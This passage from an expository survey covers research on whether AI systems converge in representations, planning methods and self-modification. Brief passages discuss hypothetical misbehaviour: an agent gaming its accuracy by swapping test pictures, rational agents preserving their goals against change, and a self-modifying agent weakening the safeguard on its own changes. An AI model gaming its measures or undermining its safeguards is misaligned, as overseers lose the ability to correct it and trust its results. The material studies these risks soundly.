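*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large networks can look similar even if they have nothing in common. Measures that compare the whole layout of two representations give higher scores by chance when each representation contains more numbers. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 12 and 40 layers, this means reporting the highest of 480 scores, which is more likely to be high by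 chance than the score for a single pair of layers.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and find the best match again. After many shuffles, they know the score $\tau$ that unrelated pairs exceed only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

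If the original score is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.4, the corrected score is only 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model. They measured overall similarity with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. The correlation between the language models' ability and CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation between ability and nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall layout.

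*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score looks only at nearby inputs and ignores exact distances, while CKA measures the overall layout and depends on exact distances. The paper therefore tests the overall layout without exact distances, by comparing each network's *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In the example with four pictures, both networks have the same tree (cat to dog, dog to car, car to truck), although they agree on only half of the nearest neighbours.

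Across the same 204 pairs, agreement between the trees also tended to rise with model size, even after the correction for chance. You et al. interpret this as convergence on a global scale. But a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The correlation of 0.968 between the tree scores and the neighbour scores is therefore not very surprising.

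Their results on distance are more informative. They rescaled the distances in each network and gave each shared link a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{t}\right),$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the link's lengths in the two networks. A smaller $t$ makes the test stricter. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained.

| $t$ | Mismatch in length that cuts a link's weight to 37% | Neighbours | Spanning trees |
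|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A factor of 2.7 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | About 10% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | About 1% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test lowers every score, but the advantage of larger models also shrank as the test became stricter. Larger models therefore seem to be more alike in which inputs they group together, but not much more alike in how far apart they place them.

### Coarse and fine agreement

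Koepke and colleagues question whether 1,024 pictures are enough to compare two networks' representations. In such a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a sports car may be the only other car, so two networks can agree on it simply because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car.

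Increasing the collection to 15 million lowered the score between vision and language models for ten neighbours from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, but fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matched. Scores fell much less for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the fall. Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

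This also affects the results of Gröger and You and their colleagues. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so what they call local agreement is fairly coarse.

Short captions leave out most of what a picture shows, which might explain the gap. To check, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for another set of pictures. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. The correlation between the two models' distances then reached only 51–58% of the correlation between two vision models' distances.

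They also tested whether newer language models continue the trend from 2024. Agreement with vision models levelled off as language models improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but it kept rising somewhat as they improved on tests closer to predicting text. The vision models stayed the same throughout, which may have held the agreement scores down.

### From representation to answer

Networks that represent a question similarly may still work out the answer differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models. They split each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first tell, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

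Untrained networks scored 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so much of the similarity must come from the networks' design. This makes the first figure weaker evidence. The size of the drop is harder to dismiss, because every layer in these models has the same width, so width can't explain it.

Networks can also behave almost identically without forming the same representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits from the same material in different orders. In one version, they reached average accuracies of 98.73% and 98.69%, but their representations differed. In the main experiment, the difference was no smaller after 50,000 training updates than after 10,000. This is only weak evidence against Huh and colleagues, because they expect convergence in large networks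 trained on many tasks, and these small networks learned one easy task.

### A common world or common training?

Even real agreement between representations might come from overlapping training data, just as correlated test scores might. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this by training pairs of small networks on data with 0% to 100% overlap. More overlap generally made the representations more similar.

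They also varied the task while keeping the data fixed. Each picture contained a coloured shape and a digit, and one network might learn to name the shape while the other named the digit. The more the tasks overlapped, the more similar the representations became. Increasing the overlap in both data and tasks had the strongest effect, but both networks in a pair always had the same architecture.

Nobody can repeat this experiment exactly with the largest models because, as *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges, fully independent training data are unattainable at that scale. The paper reports shared structure even between models trained on very different image collections, but leaves open how to separate the effect of common data from the effect of a common world.

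Wentworth, whose version of the good regulator theorem concerned what an agent must remember, gives a reason to expect agreement without common training. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* starts from the idea that an abstraction summarises the information about one part of the world that matters far away. A balloon contains more than $10^{22}$ gas molecules, but someone across the room can predict its effects from a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure. If $X$ is the full state of the gas and $Y$ is something far away, a good summary $S$ satisfies

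$$P(Y \mid X) \approx P(Y \mid S(X)).$$

The hypothesis is that short summaries like this exist for much of the world, that most human concepts are such summaries, and that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same ones. The world determines which summaries work, so an agent's design should have relatively little effect on which ones it learns.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the weaker claim that learners may reach the same abstractions when they face similar pressures and environments, and different ones when something basic about their design changes. It compares abstractions with animals' body shapes. Sharks and dolphins separately evolved similar shapes because both needed to swim fast. Squid also hunt in the sea but look completely different because they have no backbone.

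On this view, some abstractions should be much more widespread than others. Every learner has limited computing power, so almost any would benefit from arithmetic and from treating an apple as one object instead of about $10^{25}$ separate quantities. According to the post, aliens should therefore have both, but they should share our concepts of chairs and money only if they study people.

The post's main example of fragile agreement is image classifiers. They usually agree with people about what a picture shows, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. Their concepts became more human-like when researchers changed a detail of the design, training them to give consistent answers at several resolutions. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could understand, such as painting an elephant green and adding spikes to turn it into a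 dinosaur.

One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* replies that the most important pressures are nearly universal, since every agent needs to predict well with limited time and memory. The commenter expects even agents with different senses to share many abstractions. This narrows the disagreement to how much the rest of an agent's design and training matters. Both hypotheses predict agreement between similar systems, so observing it can't settle that question.

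*An Ontology of Representations* argues that scale and architecture don't lead to objective representations as automatically as these hypotheses suggest. It also argues that attributing everything to shared data underestimates how much the order of events in the world constrains what a model learns.

### What would count as a strong test?

A strong test would compare systems that have different data, bodies and objectives. For example, one robot could learn to fly through a warehouse using sonar, another could learn to pack boxes by touch, and a fixed camera system could learn to predict which goods will sell. Researchers could then present the same 100,000 objects to all three and compare each object's nearest neighbours, meaning the objects that a system represents most similarly to it. They would need to count only a few neighbours per object, correct for the overlap expected by chance,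 and change one factor at a time to see which differences reduce agreement.

Researchers would also need to check that the systems use the representations they share. In Usama and Chang's study, a classifier trained on one model predicted whether another model's answers were correct with 66% accuracy, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant information from a model changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers.

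Comparisons with the brain meet some of these conditions. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained three copies of a vision network on 10 million images each. One learned from everyday photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. They then measured how well a linear formula could predict people's brain activity from each network's representations of ordinary scenes.

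All three networks became more brain-like with training, including the two that had never seen an everyday photograph. This supports the idea that very different images share some basic features. But the network trained on photographs matched the brain best, and the other two converged only partly, in areas that handle the early stages of vision. Even for the largest network in the study, trained on 1.7 billion images, the correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged only 0.09 across the brain and peaked at 0.45.

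The three networks also had the same architecture and objective. Vision and language models differ more from each other, but they learn mostly from what people chose to photograph or write. None of the artificial networks in these studies had a body or had to act on its surroundings, so the studies can't show whether robots with different senses and goals would form the same representations.

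## Do capable agents plan in the same way?

Two agents that represent the world in the same way still have to use what they know to choose an action. They can search, which means predicting where each available action would lead and taking the one with the best result. Or they can follow a learned rule that goes straight from the situation to an action, as when an experienced driver brakes at a red light. Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, calls these direct and amortised optimisation. The second is called amortised because it spreads the heavy computation done once, in training, over all later decisions, each of which then needs little computation.

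A learned rule can reproduce the results of earlier search. For example, a programmer can have a chess program search thousands of positions and then train a network to predict which moves the search selected. The network may then play well without searching, and someone who saw only its moves could easily think it was planning.

### What search costs

An agent that has $b$ options at each step and looks $d$ steps ahead must compare $b^d$ paths. With two options and three steps, there are 8. With three options and ten steps, there are 59,049, and each further step triples the number.

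Suppose that following one path costs one unit of computation, while a learned rule costs $T$ units to train and $r$ units each time the agent uses it. After $N$ decisions, search has cost $Nb^d$ and the rule has cost $T + Nr$. If $b^d$ is larger than $r$, the rule becomes cheaper once

$$N > \frac{T}{b^d - r}.$$

The table shows when this happens for three options, a training cost of 10 million units and a cost of 10 units per use.

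| Steps ahead | Paths to compare | Decisions before the rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | Never |
| 4 | 81 | 140,846 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 170 |

A rule that matches a deeper search would probably take more compute to train, so the last row makes the rule look more efficient than it is. But the compute needed for search grows so quickly with depth that the general pattern should hold.

This calculation assumes that the goal stays the same. In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), Millidge argues that learned rules need less computation but are less flexible. An agent that searches can keep its model of the world, its planner and its goal separate, so we can replace the goal and the agent will plan for the new one. A learned rule mixes all three, so a rule that works well for one goal may be useless for another. A robot that learned only to deliver parcels may have learned nothing about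 the fire exits, because they never affected its reward.

Suppose the goal in the example changes every 10,000 decisions, and the agent has to train a new rule each time. Looking four steps ahead then takes less computation with search, but looking ten steps ahead still takes much less with the rule. Millidge expects different agents to make this trade-off differently, depending on what limits them. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* replies that language models can already pursue almost any goal a person might plausibly have. This suggests that broad training can make a learned rule fairly flexible, although it could still fail on goals unlike any in the training data.

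Conjecture notes that search also struggles when there are very many possible actions, when outcomes depend on chance, or when the agent can't see everything that matters. Many systems therefore combine the two methods. In the Go program AlphaGo, learned networks suggest promising moves and judge positions, and a search examines the best candidates. If a learned rule narrows three options to two at each of ten steps, the number of paths falls from 59,049 to 1,024.

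### Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like parts?

In 2019 the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem* describes the idea that it probably does as a "pre-formal conjecture", because nobody has yet defined the terms precisely enough to prove or refute it.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a 2024 post by Alex Altair, defines the behaviour and the structure in question more specifically. The behaviour is steering many different environments towards particular outcomes. The structure has three parts: a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values used to choose the preferred result. The theorems on world models concern only the first part.

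As with world models, a lookup table is the obvious counterexample, in this case one that lists an action for every possible history of observations. Altair suggests excluding such tables by limiting the description length of the policy. The policies that remain are

$$\{\pi : \text{performance}(\pi, t) \ge r \ \text{ and } \ \text{length}(\pi) \le n\},$$

where $t$ is how long the policy has run, $r$ is the required performance and $n$ is the longest description allowed. If the agent makes one yes-or-no observation per step, there are about a million possible histories after 20 steps and $10^{30}$ after 100. Any fixed limit on memory will therefore exclude the full table eventually. The limit must still be loose enough to admit a planner, since a very short program can't do much of anything.

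Ruling out the table still leaves agents that don't plan. In Altair's example, an agent can reach the exit of any maze without loops by always following the left-hand wall. This rule is extremely short but involves no model or predictions. The tests therefore have to be varied enough that simple tricks fail, for instance by including mazes with loops.

A commenter on Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* suggests another possible counterexample. A virus can steer a whole population towards coughing without planning anything. The commenter adds that perhaps something that plans must have built the virus. This reply works well for a table that a programmer filled in, but most viruses evolved, so accepting it here would mean counting natural selection as a planner.

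A limit on description length also doesn't restrict computing time. A chess program that searches every line of play needs little more than the rules of chess, but it would take impractically long to choose a move. A trained chess network may need a hundred million stored numbers but can choose a move almost instantly. Search is therefore favoured when memory is limited, and learned rules when time is. Even if someone proved Altair's conjecture, it might have little bearing on agents that have plenty of memory and have to act fast.

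Altair thinks some version of the conjecture is probably true but accepts that a class of policies might perform perfectly without any of this structure, and nobody has proved either claim.

### Plans in a box-pushing network

Researchers have also looked for planning inside networks that nobody designed to plan. They mostly use two tools. A *probe* is a simple formula that estimates some fact, such as a future move, from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes along the way. In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations to see whether the network's behaviour changes too. They need both tools because a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

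One of the best-studied examples is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied this agent, a network that had learned the game from rewards. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, but let it process each position three times before moving.

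For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the network had to wait five steps before its first move, the predicted routes became more accurate, as we would expect if it was still working on its plan.

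Bush and colleagues then tested whether these routes guided the network's behaviour. They used levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They used patterns from the probes to change the activations, marking the short route as never used and the long one as the route to take. An intervention succeeded only if the network solved the level by the long route. The table gives the range of success rates across the network's three layers.

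| Intervention | Patterns from trained probes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the long route | 90.1–98.8% | 27.8–33.7% |
| Player pushes a box along the long route | 56.2–80.6% | 4.1–31.5% |

The learned patterns had a much more reliable effect than the random patterns, whose effect varied greatly. This is strong evidence that the network uses its plans.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each storing one number per square. The researchers found that 59 of these hold future moves. Erasing what those 59 had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels explains only a small part of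 the difference.

The network builds a route from both ends, with activity spreading one square at a time forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route hits an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase it. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Working from both ends can save a lot of computation. With $b$ options at each of $d$ steps, two searches of half the depth need only about $2b^{d/2}$ paths, compared with $b^d$ for a single search. For three options and ten steps, that is 486 paths instead of 59,049.

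This differs from a textbook planner, which would add up the expected rewards along each route. In Sokoban, each step slightly reduces the reward, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the stored routes record this reduction. The network selects short routes because they connect first. The algorithm that training produced also differs from the forward search that engineers usually build into planning systems.

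Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four other networks they had trained separately. The five networks converged on a method, but they all had the same architecture. This architecture processes each square together with its neighbours, which suits a plan that spreads across a board. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with another architecture, so the ability to plan may not depend on this design even if the method does.

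### Look-ahead and habit in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with search. During training, the network learns to predict how often the search visited each move, so the rule it learns reflects earlier searches. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) removes the search and examines whether the network looks ahead by itself.

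"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela's network on about 22,500 of 900,000 chess puzzles. These were puzzles that Leela's network could solve but a weaker one couldn't, because an easy puzzle might not require looking ahead. A probe reading the network's internal activations could predict the player's second move, the one after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy.

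For the intervention, the researchers slightly changed each position so that the original best move was no longer good. They then copied the activations for a single square from the changed position into the original one. When they chose the square where the player's second move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability $p$ are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, so a drop of this size would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential gave an average drop of 0.55, which would reduce 50% to only 37%.

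*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) finds signs that the network considers several possible continuations and looks as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. That seems to be close to its limit. Such a limit fits Conjecture's expectation that a network with a fixed number of layers would struggle to carry out a powerful search, because the search has to repeat the same operations many times. The importance of particular future moves depended heavily on the type of puzzle, so the network may not always look ahead in the same way.

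Other results point more towards a collection of heuristics. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In one puzzle, it ranked queen moves highest at first, then captures, then checks, and chose the winning knight sacrifice only at the end.

Sandmann and colleagues also found 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer had the right move but the final layer chose another. The network's look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and 87.3% of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When they changed the activations to counteract this preference, the network found the right move in 71.7% of them.

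So look-ahead is one influence on Leela's choice, and learned preferences can outweigh it. The late layers still help a great deal overall. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2,268 and the version that stopped at layer 10 was rated 1,082. These studies used mostly difficult puzzles, so they don't show how much the network relies on look-ahead in an ordinary game.

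### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model could complete a rhyming couplet. A model that improvises writes the line word by word and looks for a rhyme when it reaches the end, while a model that plans chooses the rhyme first and then finds words that lead up to it. If we change the planned rhyme, the earlier words in the line should change too.

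*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "like a starving rabbit". Activations representing "rabbit" had already appeared at the line break. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead, changing both the rhyming word and the words before it. Maar and colleagues point out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a single closed model.

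They therefore tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they calculated the average difference in activations near the end of the first line. Adding this difference at a single token made most models produce the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words leading up to the rhyme made it more likely. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model supplied the original type of rhyme more often than expected by chance, even without the first line to rhyme with. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal among language models with at least a billion parameters.

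*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found less uniform results across model sizes. Changing the intended rhyme altered the words before it more than sampling randomness did in models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme fairly well. When they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of cases, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two still relied on the last word of the first line, and changing the activations there redirected their rhymes.

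In Gemma, most of the information reached the line break through five *attention heads*, components that move information between tokens. Changing only what these heads carried redirected the rhyme in 57% of cases. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%, but Gemma still clearly differs from the other two models.

This is fairly direct evidence against a single method, because all three models are transformers trained to predict text, yet they handle the same task differently. It also shows that a successful probe can be misleading, since the information at the line break was present in all three models but had a clear effect in only one. Qwen and Llama may still plan rather than improvise, because a model could plan a line while repeatedly referring back to the word it has to rhyme with.

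### Apes and ravens

Animals offer a more independent comparison than networks with similar designs. The last common ancestor of apes and ravens lived more than 300 million years ago, and a raven's brain has no layered cortex like an ape's. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans could choose a suitable tool and save it for use up to 14 hours later. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath found that ravens could also prepare to use a tool, or to trade a token for food, up to 17 hours later.

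These experiments suggest that two very different lineages evolved the ability to prepare for a future need, but they provide much less evidence about how the animals do it. In 2018 Johan Lind simulated both studies with a simple learner that builds associations between situations, actions and rewards. A tool gained value for the learner because choosing it had previously led to food, and the learner did not simulate any future events. The simulations reproduced the main patterns in both studies, and Lind concluded that this kind of learning might explain the results completely.

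Changing the goal would be a better test. Suppose a raven has learned that one tool opens a box of meat and another opens a box of fruit, and it then eats meat until it no longer wants any. A raven that plans should choose the fruit tool next time, while one that relies only on the learned value of each tool should keep choosing the meat tool until experience changes that value. Even if apes and ravens both passed, their brains might search in different ways, and finding out would require something like the interventions on networks.

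### One skill or a family of methods?

An agent may not always plan in the same way. According to Conjecture, people mostly act on learned rules when a task is familiar or they are distracted, but can plan when a task is new and they have the energy. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly say that an artificial agent may react using one-step predictions most of the time, and simulate longer sequences only when it needs to compare them.

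This makes it unlikely that capable agents share a single planning skill. The Sokoban network extends routes from both ends, Leela combines a few moves of look-ahead with learned preferences, and even three language models differ in how they reach a rhyme. But their similarity goes beyond behaviour. Changing how the Sokoban network or Leela represents a future move changes what it does now, which wouldn't happen if it only reacted to the current position.

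The evidence fits a family of planning methods better than a single method. On this view, using information about the future to choose an action is probably useful enough for many kinds of agent to converge on it, but the algorithm depends on the task, the architecture, and how much time and memory the agent has. If this is right, two agents with the same score but very different computing power should plan less alike than two with different scores but similar tasks, designs and computing power, which researchers could test.

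## Does self-modification lead agents towards one design?

How an agent plans seems to depend partly on its architecture, but an agent that can rewrite its own program doesn't have to keep the architecture it started with. If every agent has a reason to repair certain flaws, agents that start out very different could become more alike. Steve Omohundro made an argument of this kind in 2007 and 2008, about repairs that an agent would make for its own benefit even without rivals.

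### Repairing inconsistent preferences

According to Omohundro, an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. If it notices this, it has a reason to repair those preferences, because most goals are easier to achieve with more resources. If it keeps finding and repairing such flaws, it becomes an *expected-utility maximiser*.

Such an agent gives each possible outcome $o$ a number $u(o)$, its utility, and takes the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

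$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to outcome $o$ if it takes action $a$. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit this formula if its preferences meet a few conditions. One condition is that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

The *money pump* shows how breaking this condition can waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to exchange any item for one it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader offers it C, then B, then A again. It accepts each time, so it ends with A again and $3 less. If it started with $300, it will have no money left after 100 cycles.

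The agent can stop this by reversing any one of the three preferences. Reversing the first gives the order B, C, A; reversing the second gives C, A, B; and reversing the third gives A, B, C. All three orders are consistent, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over the others. Two identical agents could therefore repair the same flaw differently and end up with different preferences.

The agent could also keep its preferences but refuse to buy back anything it has traded away, in which case it would lose at most $2. If it never meets a trader who exploits its preferences, it may lose nothing and have no reason to change.

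### Convergent rationality

Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, discusses the more general *convergent rationality thesis*, that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable. Being rational here roughly means choosing actions for their consequences.

Imagine a program that learns to label pictures as accurately as possible. Some pictures are too blurred to label reliably, so better predictions alone can't make it 100% accurate, but replacing all the test pictures with pictures of cats could. A rational agent that cared only about accuracy would do this if it could. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning algorithms don't, even when they have the opportunity. Under a strong version of the thesis, they would start to do so with enough capacity and training pressure.

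Krueger suspects that this strong version is wrong. Omohundro's argument seems to assume an agent that is already rational enough to notice its flaws and want to fix them, and the picture-labelling program may never become that rational. Improvement could also stop early, or continue without ever producing a fundamentally different kind of reasoning. Krueger compares the latter to counting, where we can keep adding 1 but never reach infinity.

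Replies to the post give examples on both sides. One commenter imagines an agent that is rational except for a built-in certainty that 51 is prime, which it can't correct in itself. If the agent designs a successor, it has no reason to build in this belief, because it expects the successor to reach the same conclusion by calculation. The successor instead finds that 51 is 3 × 17, so the flaw disappears even though the first agent never recognised it.

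Donald Hobson describes how self-modification would change the form of a flaw and make it permanent. Suppose an agent cares only about the next hour. At noon it cares about events until 1 pm, but at 12:30 it will care about events until 1:30, so the noon version has a reason to build a successor that will only ever care about the hour from noon to 1 pm. The successor's goals would be stable but very strange, and they would be different if the agent had rewritten itself at 3 pm. Krueger replies that an agent that considers only its current decision probably wouldn't build a successor, except by accident.

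The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is vacuous here, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. For an agent with policy $\pi$, we can define utility over complete histories $h$ as

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is one that } \pi \text{ would choose} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent gets 1, the highest possible utility, whatever its policy is. Even the victim of the money pump maximises a utility function of this kind, one that assigns the highest utility to paying $3 to get A back. So we can't predict anything from the claim that agents become expected-utility maximisers unless we restrict what utility can depend on, for example to what the agent owns at the end.

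Krueger accepts this but thinks that in practice we can identify agents with goals and work out how they depart from rationality. Yudkowsky requires that positing goals shorten our description of events, which would exclude most contrived utility functions.

Shah still expects advanced AI systems to pursue goals, because people want to achieve things and know how to build systems that pursue goals. Steven Byrnes makes a similar argument in another reply. This would make AI systems more alike because of what their developers want, not because of self-modification. Abram Demski argues that the thesis deserves attention even at a probability of only about 1%, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that it is true.

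Even if all capable agents became expected-utility maximisers in some meaningful sense, they could still have different goals, because the formula works with any $u$, and different abilities, because it works with any $P$. For example, one agent might give accurate probabilities for recessions and poor ones for eclipses, and another the reverse. The formula also doesn't specify how to calculate the answer, so one agent might search through possible futures while another follows a learned rule. Agents would therefore still be spread widely across Grace's space of general intelligence if Omohundro's conclusion were correct.

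### Changes that an agent can prove beneficial

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is worthwhile. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. While the machine pursues its objective, part of it searches for a proof that a change to its code would increase its expected utility. The proof has to account for the time that the search and the change take, since the machine could have used that time to earn reward. Once it finds a proof, it makes the change permanently.

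A Gödel machine can in principle make any improvement it can prove, but it may miss important ones that it can't. Legg's theorem implies that beyond a certain level, nobody can prove that a particular predictor is as general as it is. A Gödel machine might therefore never adopt an excellent predictor, being unable to prove how good the predictor is. Two machines that start with different assumptions can prove different things, so they may stop at different designs.

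Even without these limits, rational agents would have a reason to keep their goals. Omohundro argued that an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions share it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) studies this formally, assuming that an agent's beliefs and utility don't depend on whether it has modified itself. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) explains that the 2016 paper proves the option to self-modify does no harm to a perfectly rational agent, because such an agent foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its current goals. For example, an agent that wants to win at chess will not turn itself into one that wants to lose. Agents that protect different goals will therefore stay different, which counts against complete convergence.

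### Small errors that grow

No real agent is perfectly rational. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best possible total utility by a small amount $\epsilon$. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts the future, so that each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. If the agent can modify itself, its expected loss by step $t$, measured from that step onwards, can be as large as

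$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The second term is the most that any agent could lose. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, this gives the following limits.

| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 51 | 1.3 |
| 101 | 16.9 |
| 105 and later | 20 |

Discounting causes the problem. Losing everything from step 105 onwards reduces the value at step 1 by only $20 \times 0.95^{104}$, or about 0.096. This is within the agent's 0.1 margin of error, so it may write a successor that works perfectly for 104 steps and is useless afterwards. An otherwise similar agent that can't modify itself never loses more than 0.1 if it always chooses within 0.1 of the best.

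Errors in knowledge don't grow like this. Suppose an agent always makes the best choice according to its own beliefs and goals, but these are slightly wrong. With the same discounting, an error of 0.01 in the utility of each step reduces its total discounted utility by at most 0.4, and an error of 0.01 in its probabilities reduces it by at most about 6.4, however long the agent runs. The second loss is large, but self-modification doesn't increase it.

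These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every agent will do so badly. They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way and that nobody corrects it. But an agent that starts very close to perfect rationality can move steadily away from it, so perfect rationality may not be an attractor. We would need a further argument to show that agents usually move towards it.

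Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, identify a different danger, in which each change looks like an improvement when judged by the available evidence. Suppose an agent sorts numbers into two groups by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each number. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any 10 examples perfectly, even if their groups were chosen by coin toss. A perfect fit to 10 examples is therefore no evidence that the agent will sort an eleventh correctly. If the agent raises the degree whenever this improves its fit, its score on past examples may keep rising while its predictions get worse.

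Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-modifying agent keeps a standard guarantee from learning theory if and only if there is a fixed limit on the *capacity* of all the rules it could reach, taken together. The guarantee is that, with enough examples, the agent will probably do almost as well as the best rule available to it, whatever process generates the examples. The capacity of a family of rules is the largest number of examples it can fit, whatever their labels.

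Even without the guarantee, an agent may still learn well from the data it encounters. The proof that an agent will keep adding capacity without limit also depends on the assumption that it values capacity for its own sake. Any computer with finite memory has a finite capacity, though this may be far too large for the data it has.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a safeguard that lets the agent accept a change only if the new rules belong to a family whose capacity has a fixed limit and errors on separate test examples fall by more than a set margin. With high probability, each accepted change reduces the true error rate by at least some amount $\tau$. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has 10%, and $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most 10 changes. It may stop before it finds the best rule, because it rejects smaller improvements.

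An agent that can edit the safeguard may have a reason to weaken it. Someone would need to protect the safeguard, or the agent would need a second safeguard for changes to the first, and then perhaps a third. Wang, Dorchen and Jin don't claim to have solved this problem.

### Programs that improve themselves

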